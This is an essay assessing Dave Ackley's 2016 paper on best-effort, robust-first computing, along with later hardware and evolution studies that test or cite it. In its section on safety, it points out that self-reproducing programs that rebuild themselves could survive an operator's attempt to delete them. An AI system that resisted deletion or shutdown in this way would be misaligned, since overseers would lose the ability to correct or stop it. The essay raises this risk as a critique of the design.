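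In answer to other questions about the design, Ackley defended small atoms because they can move easily, and said that restricting interactions to neighbours made the machine more expressive. In an earlier session on memory, Dave Andersen of Carnegie Mellon had worried about random bit flips, and Margo Seltzer of Harvard had answered that they were very unlikely in practice. If so, there was little reason to build a machine designed to handle them.

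In their paper, Ackley and Cannon had anticipated the complaint that the machine would be too painful to program, and had replied, "You might well be right. Let's find out."

### What Ackley and others built later

Ackley later developed SPLAT, an extension of ulam for describing two-dimensional patterns, and used it to make a simulated cell with a membrane that can split and fuse. In 2018 the web developer Andrew Walpole began rebuilding the model to run in a browser, as he describes in *MFM.rocks*.

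The larger effort was the T2 Tile Project, which aimed to build the machine in hardware. Ackley had started building by November 2019, according to *Dave Ackley's T2-Tile Project, First Thoughts* (2019), a blog post by a physicist who had followed his work for years. Hurst (2021) reported in *Why we might transform computers into “tiles”* that Ackley, by then retired from the university, had several working prototypes. They were flat boxes with connectors on all four sides, and a picture showed seven running together.

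Hurst writes that users can add or remove tiles while the system keeps running. He also says that the design has no CPU and no von Neumann architecture, which is wrong for individual tiles. Seven connected tiles show that the hardware can work, but not whether it would still perform well with thousands or millions of tiles. Ackley's public collection of demonstration programs for the tiles, *These Are Not The Demos You Are Looking For*, carries a warning that it is "permanently" a work in progress.

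In 2023 Ackley published *A robust programmable replicator for an indefinitely scalable machine* at an artificial life conference. In *Trust, but Verify*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues (2026) cite it as an example of work aimed at "bespoke experimental hardware". They call Ackley's exploration of computing without determinism "particularly ambitious, and outspoken", but they tested best-effort computing on existing machines instead.

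### A test on ordinary computers

Moreno and colleagues study digital evolution, in which populations of small programs reproduce, mutate and compete. They split a simulation of evolving multicellular life across a computer cluster, giving each process its own 3,600 cells. In the conventional version, the processes stayed synchronized, so fast ones had to wait for slow ones. In the best-effort version, each process ran at its own pace and could drop messages when its outgoing buffer was full.

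Since the work per process stayed constant, a perfect system would run as fast on 64 processes as on one. The best-effort version kept 92% of its single-process speed, compared with 47% for the synchronized version. Some simulated organisms take longer to compute than others, which probably explains most of the gap.

They also tested a graph-colouring problem, in which each point in a grid must have a different colour from its neighbours. The solver uses three colours, and a point that clashes with a neighbour may switch to another colour at random. With 64 processes, best-effort running was 12.5 times as fast and left 73% less error. The task suits this approach because a point that changes based on an outdated message can be corrected later.

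Typical performance also held up when the researchers increased the number of processes from 64 to 256, although the worst delays and message losses became more extreme. They traced the most extreme ones to a single malfunctioning computer. Including that computer in a run made the worst delays and losses much worse, in some cases by orders of magnitude, but hardly affected the typical process.

These results support the principle that software can gain speed by tolerating some disorder, but they don't test Ackley's machine. The cluster had no tiles, atoms or self-repairing programs, and its processes handled late and missing messages, not wrong values. Moreno and colleagues argue that software can detect corrupted data with little computation, for example by using checksums, and discard it. If that works in general, programs need to handle missing data much more often than undetected errors.

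A second study used the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine, an AI chip whose layout is closer to Ackley's. It has 883,350 small processors in a grid, each with 48 kilobytes of memory and direct links only to its neighbours. From late February 2026, a fault on one of these chips flipped bits in about 5% of the data words copied off the chip from one small region. The simulation itself ran correctly, but the fault corrupted 0.03% of the digital genomes that the researchers extracted. Because they were reconstructing ancestry from a sample, they could discard the bad data and keep working for the two months that the chip remained in service.

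The same project shows how best-effort computing can distort a result. The researchers found from the family trees that many lineages had travelled from the bottom of the chip to the top. Migration between neighbouring processors ran without synchronization and slightly favoured that direction. The bias accumulated over many generations, and the researchers had to correct it. A program that evaluates candidate solutions without waiting for all of them can have a similar problem, since it may favour some just because they are quick to evaluate.

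Best-effort programs also lose exact reproducibility, which ByteDance relied on to find its faulty GPUs. Moreno and colleagues suggest monitoring delays, lost messages and differences in speed instead, which is how they found the malfunctioning computer. They are also more cautious than Ackley about where to allow errors. An error in the core of a computation can spread through every later step, so they suggest that some projects keep the core reliable and use best-effort methods only for recording what happens.

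Moreno and colleagues also disagree with Ackley's choice of hardware. They think researchers should adapt their software to the limits of AI chips instead of waiting for machines of their own, because chip makers design their most powerful products for AI.

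## What the paper asked of AI researchers, and how they responded

When the imaginary listener asks how all this affects AI, Ackley replies in seven sentences, but only the last three are about AI research.

### Neats and scruffies

Those three sentences refer to an old division in the field. "Neats" build AI on formal logic and proof, while "scruffies" build whatever works. Suppose a household robot has to find a cup. A neat might give it two facts (the cup is on the tray, and the tray is in the kitchen) and a rule that anything on a tray is wherever the tray is. The robot then deduces that the cup is in the kitchen, which must be true if the facts and the rule are true. A scruffy might have the robot look first where it has most often found cups. Nobody can prove that this robot will succeed, but one wrong fact is less likely to mislead it badly. The quarrel could be bitter, and some researchers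 outside the logic camp complained that its members dismissed everyone else's work as not really AI.

Ackley argues that the dominance of deterministic hardware has given the neats "sole possession of the home court advantage". He doesn't explain why they benefit more than the scruffies. A likely reason is that errors can do unusual damage to logic, because in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. Suppose the robot has deduced that the cup is in the kitchen, and a hardware fault then adds the statement that it is not. The first statement implies that either the cup is in the kitchen or the house is on fire. The second rules out the kitchen, so the robot can conclude that the house is on fire. The same fault might only send the scruffy's robot to the wrong cupboard.

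Neats have some defences, though. Logicians have devised systems that block this kind of inference. A second computer can also check each step of a finished proof, usually with far less work than finding it took. Most errors in the search would then waste time without letting a false result through.

When Ackley calls on the neats to "try playing an away game", he means they should work without the guarantee of perfect execution. Von Neumann and Gács had already done so in their work on unreliable parts. Ackley was interested in this kind of work too. In his March 2016 statement for the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which Wright published, he said that he and his collaborators were pursuing "quantified correctness in a formal framework", including average and worst-case robustness.

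The claim of "sole possession" is harder to defend. A scruffy's program also runs on an ordinary computer, and a flipped bit in a memory address can crash it just as easily. Neural networks, which learn from examples and come with few proofs, are closer to the scruffy side, and they have done extremely well on conventional hardware. In *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale*, Moreno, Yang and colleagues (2024) write that people commonly date the turning point to an image-recognition network trained on more than one GPU, citing a 2012 paper. Commercial investment then led to better chips, which allowed larger networks. This was under way four years before Ackley's talk, so deterministic hardware was hardly holding that branch of AI back.

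### What a researcher was supposed to do

Ackley asked researchers to stop assuming that hardware executes programs perfectly, to write software that continually rebuilds itself, and to help develop the science and engineering of best-effort computing.

The second part is the most specific. Ackley says traditional programmers build a structure once and trust it to stay intact, whereas robust-first programmers have the software refresh it "as needed, or at some rate, or both". To see how much this could help, suppose each fact in the robot's memory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption per hour. If the robot stores its facts once and never checks them, faults will have corrupted about 63% of them after 1,000 hours.

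Now suppose the robot works out every fact afresh each hour. A corrupted fact stays wrong for half an hour on average, so only about 0.05% of the facts are wrong at any moment, however long the robot runs. In general, if errors strike each fact at a low rate $\lambda$ and the robot refreshes it at intervals of $\tau$, the fraction of facts that are wrong is

$$f \approx \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

Refreshing twice as often halves the errors and doubles the work.

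This works only if the robot has a reliable source to refresh from. It can look at the stove again to check that it is off, but it can't easily go back to the thousands of pictures from which it learned to recognise a stove. It would have to store the pictures or keep spare copies of what it learned, and faults could corrupt those too. Ackley doesn't discuss how a learning system would protect what it had learned, which is surprising given his background in neural networks.

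Ackley appeals for help in the paper's last answer, which is about who funded the work. He says many people and organisations will eventually have to contribute, and adds, "Perhaps you will be part of that." In the CCC statement, he lists projects already under way, including the Movable Feast Machine, the ulam language and libraries of reusable best-effort software.

Ackley proposed no AI task, benchmark, learning method or milestone for the machine. His examples sort numbers and route data. An AI researcher who left the talk convinced would have had to invent the first experiment, perhaps training a small image classifier on the machine and measuring its accuracy as tiles failed. A Blue Sky paper didn't have to include such an experiment, but describing one would have made the proposal much easier to take up and easier to prove wrong.

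Ackley was a little more specific at a later workshop, described in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021). He argued that many challenges in evolutionary computation, the design of programs by variation and selection, would be answered by thinking about embodiment, by which he meant factors internal to the organism rather than its surroundings. One objection raised in the discussion was that animal bodies evolved on top of billions of years of microbial evolution, so giving programs bodies might not advance the field much. Ackley accepted the general point but thought that more modest applications could still progress. He advised researchers to be clear about the shortcuts they take and how these affect the scalability of their algorithms, which they could do without a new kind of computer.

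### What Ackley meant by safety

Ackley worries that fragile, insecure machines are gaining responsibility. In the AAAI paper he calls determinism "a perpetual computer security nightmare" and says alternative systems could be "inherently tough, good at their jobs, and hard to attack". In the CCC statement he says that computing has almost no deep robustness, and that this is increasingly risky as people give machines "ever more real-world responsibilities". He expects a best-effort system to tend to do something sensible even when stressed beyond its normal limits.

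Neither text discusses the goals of AI systems or human control over them. Greene, Rossi and colleagues addressed goals in another winning paper from the same track, *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (2016). They argued that machines such as self-driving cars, companion robots and medical diagnosis systems should follow safety constraints and moral values aligned with those of humans.

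A machine could satisfy one of these concerns but not the other. For example, a self-driving car might have a rule to brake for pedestrians. If a memory fault erased the rule, robust-first software could restore it from a spare copy. But if the programmers had written the rule badly, so that the car braked only for adults, the software would restore the bad rule just as reliably.

Some of the properties Ackley wants could make human control harder. He hopes that programs will reproduce and "spontaneously colonize new hardware". His switch began to rebuild itself after he reset three of its four tiles, and his design rule forbids relying on a global reset. The same properties that help a useful program survive an accident would help a harmful one survive an operator's attempt to delete it. The operator could still cut the power, but on a shared machine that would stop everyone else's programs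 too. Ackley doesn't discuss how else people might stop such a program.

### Were the costs of determinism rising too high?

Ackley told the neats that the costs of playing on their home court were "rising too high". He gave no figure for those costs in AI, and his complaints elsewhere in the paper about clock speeds, memory and security apply to computing in general.

If he meant the price of getting a given result from AI, later evidence strongly contradicts him. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a particular benchmark score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched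 that score for $0.0004 a question.

The fall was somewhat slower for games and puzzles (7- to 10-fold a year) and faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold). It also slows as a given level of performance gets older, from about 66% a quarter at first to 32% a quarter two years later, which is still a 4.7-fold fall each year.

These figures are not a direct test of deterministic hardware. Roodman and Bye found that AI became cheaper about six times as fast as computing did, so much of the fall in price probably came from better models and software. They also call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. One reader commented that investors are subsidising AI companies, so prices may be falling partly because the companies accept losses. The estimates also go back only to 2021, so they don't cover the time when Ackley spoke. A direct test would compare the cost of the same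 AI task on deterministic and best-effort machines, but Ackley's machine has never run such a task.

Ackley could reply that price doesn't measure robustness or security. A model that answers a science question for a fraction of a cent may still be easy to attack, and the benchmark price leaves out the damage from an attack. Another reader made a similar point in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, arguing that in real work customers also pay for retries, for checking and for a person to approve the result. The reader expected this "price of trust" to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

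This is a reasonable reply, but it changes the claim. To support the new claim, Ackley would need to show that losses from fragile and insecure AI are growing, and that deterministic hardware causes a substantial share of them. Silent data corruption in AI training is one such loss, but engineers have found ways to limit it on existing machines. Many security failures come from mistakes in software design, which different hardware would not necessarily prevent.

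### Prizes, citations and silence

At AAAI-16, the CCC gave awards for Blue Sky papers to Ackley, the team of Greene and Rossi, and Don Perlis of the University of Maryland. In *Five Dimensions of Reasoning in the Wild* (2016), Perlis argued that reasoning works poorly when isolated from an agent's needs and the wider world. He suggested a new data structure that would combine stored knowledge with aspects of perception. Like Ackley, he wanted researchers to give up a convenient simplification, but his proposal was about reasoning itself, so it was much closer to what AI researchers already did.

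Despite the award, Ackley's paper received little lasting attention. OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications, counted seven citations by June 2026. No AI researcher appears to have published a criticism of the paper. The recorded objections to Ackley's machine came from operating-systems researchers, five years before the AAAI talk. AI researchers may have been silent partly because there was no AI experiment to repeat or dispute, and their silence isn't evidence that they found the argument wrong.

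One digital evolution paper does cite Ackley's. In *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm* (2025), Singhvi, Wagner and colleagues wanted to reconstruct the family trees of simulated organisms running on a Cerebras chip. A crashed processor or lost message can damage a complete record of births, and they cite Ackley on the importance of this problem in very large systems.

Their solution is close to his thinking. Each organism inherits a string of random markers and adds a new one at birth, so two organisms whose markers match up to a certain generation probably share ancestors up to that point. Researchers can estimate the family tree from whichever organisms they recover. Singhvi and colleagues' new method rebuilt trees from a billion organisms in under three hours. They cite the 2016 paper only once, as background, and do not use its argument about AI.

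Artificial-life researchers more often cite Ackley's other work. A 2026 study of best-effort computing by Moreno and colleagues lists five of his publications but not the AAAI paper. In 2024, Moreno and colleagues praised ulam and the T2 Tile Project for fitting the rules of a simulation to the hardware it runs on. They also noted that Ackley had put "bar codes" on his self-copying programs to trace their ancestry, and called the resemblance to their own markers "convergent thinking". The two groups apparently reached the idea separately, so the similarity is not a sign of his influence.

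Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, credit Ackley with a more important idea, indefinite scalability, though they cite his 2014 paper with Small. They turn his rule for designing computers into a standard for judging open-ended evolution, which is evolution that keeps producing novelty, as life on Earth seems to do. They describe "indefinitely scalable complexity" as a hallmark of such systems, meaning that a world with twice the space, or twice the time, should have room for twice as much complexity. This standard is demanding. In one simulation they discuss, the complexity of the most complex individual grew only with the logarithm of the system's size limits, so raising the limits from a thousand to a million would merely double it.

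Programmers have also preferred a different Ackley paper. In March 2024 the programming podcast Future of Coding devoted an episode to his 2013 essay with the card-sorting experiment. The show notes, *Beyond Efficiency by Dave Ackley* (2024), call the essay's argument "compelling" and mention the AAAI paper only in a joke about the songwriter Randy Newman.

One of the hosts gave his own examples of the trade-off between robustness and efficiency, all from systems that spread work or data across several machines or disks. RAID, for instance, stores data redundantly so it can survive losing a disk. Byzantine fault tolerance lets a group of computers agree even when some of them send false messages, and its standard form needs four computers to tolerate one such faulty computer. Engineers developed both for conventional computers, which suggests that programmers can adopt much of Ackley's robust-first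 approach without his machine.
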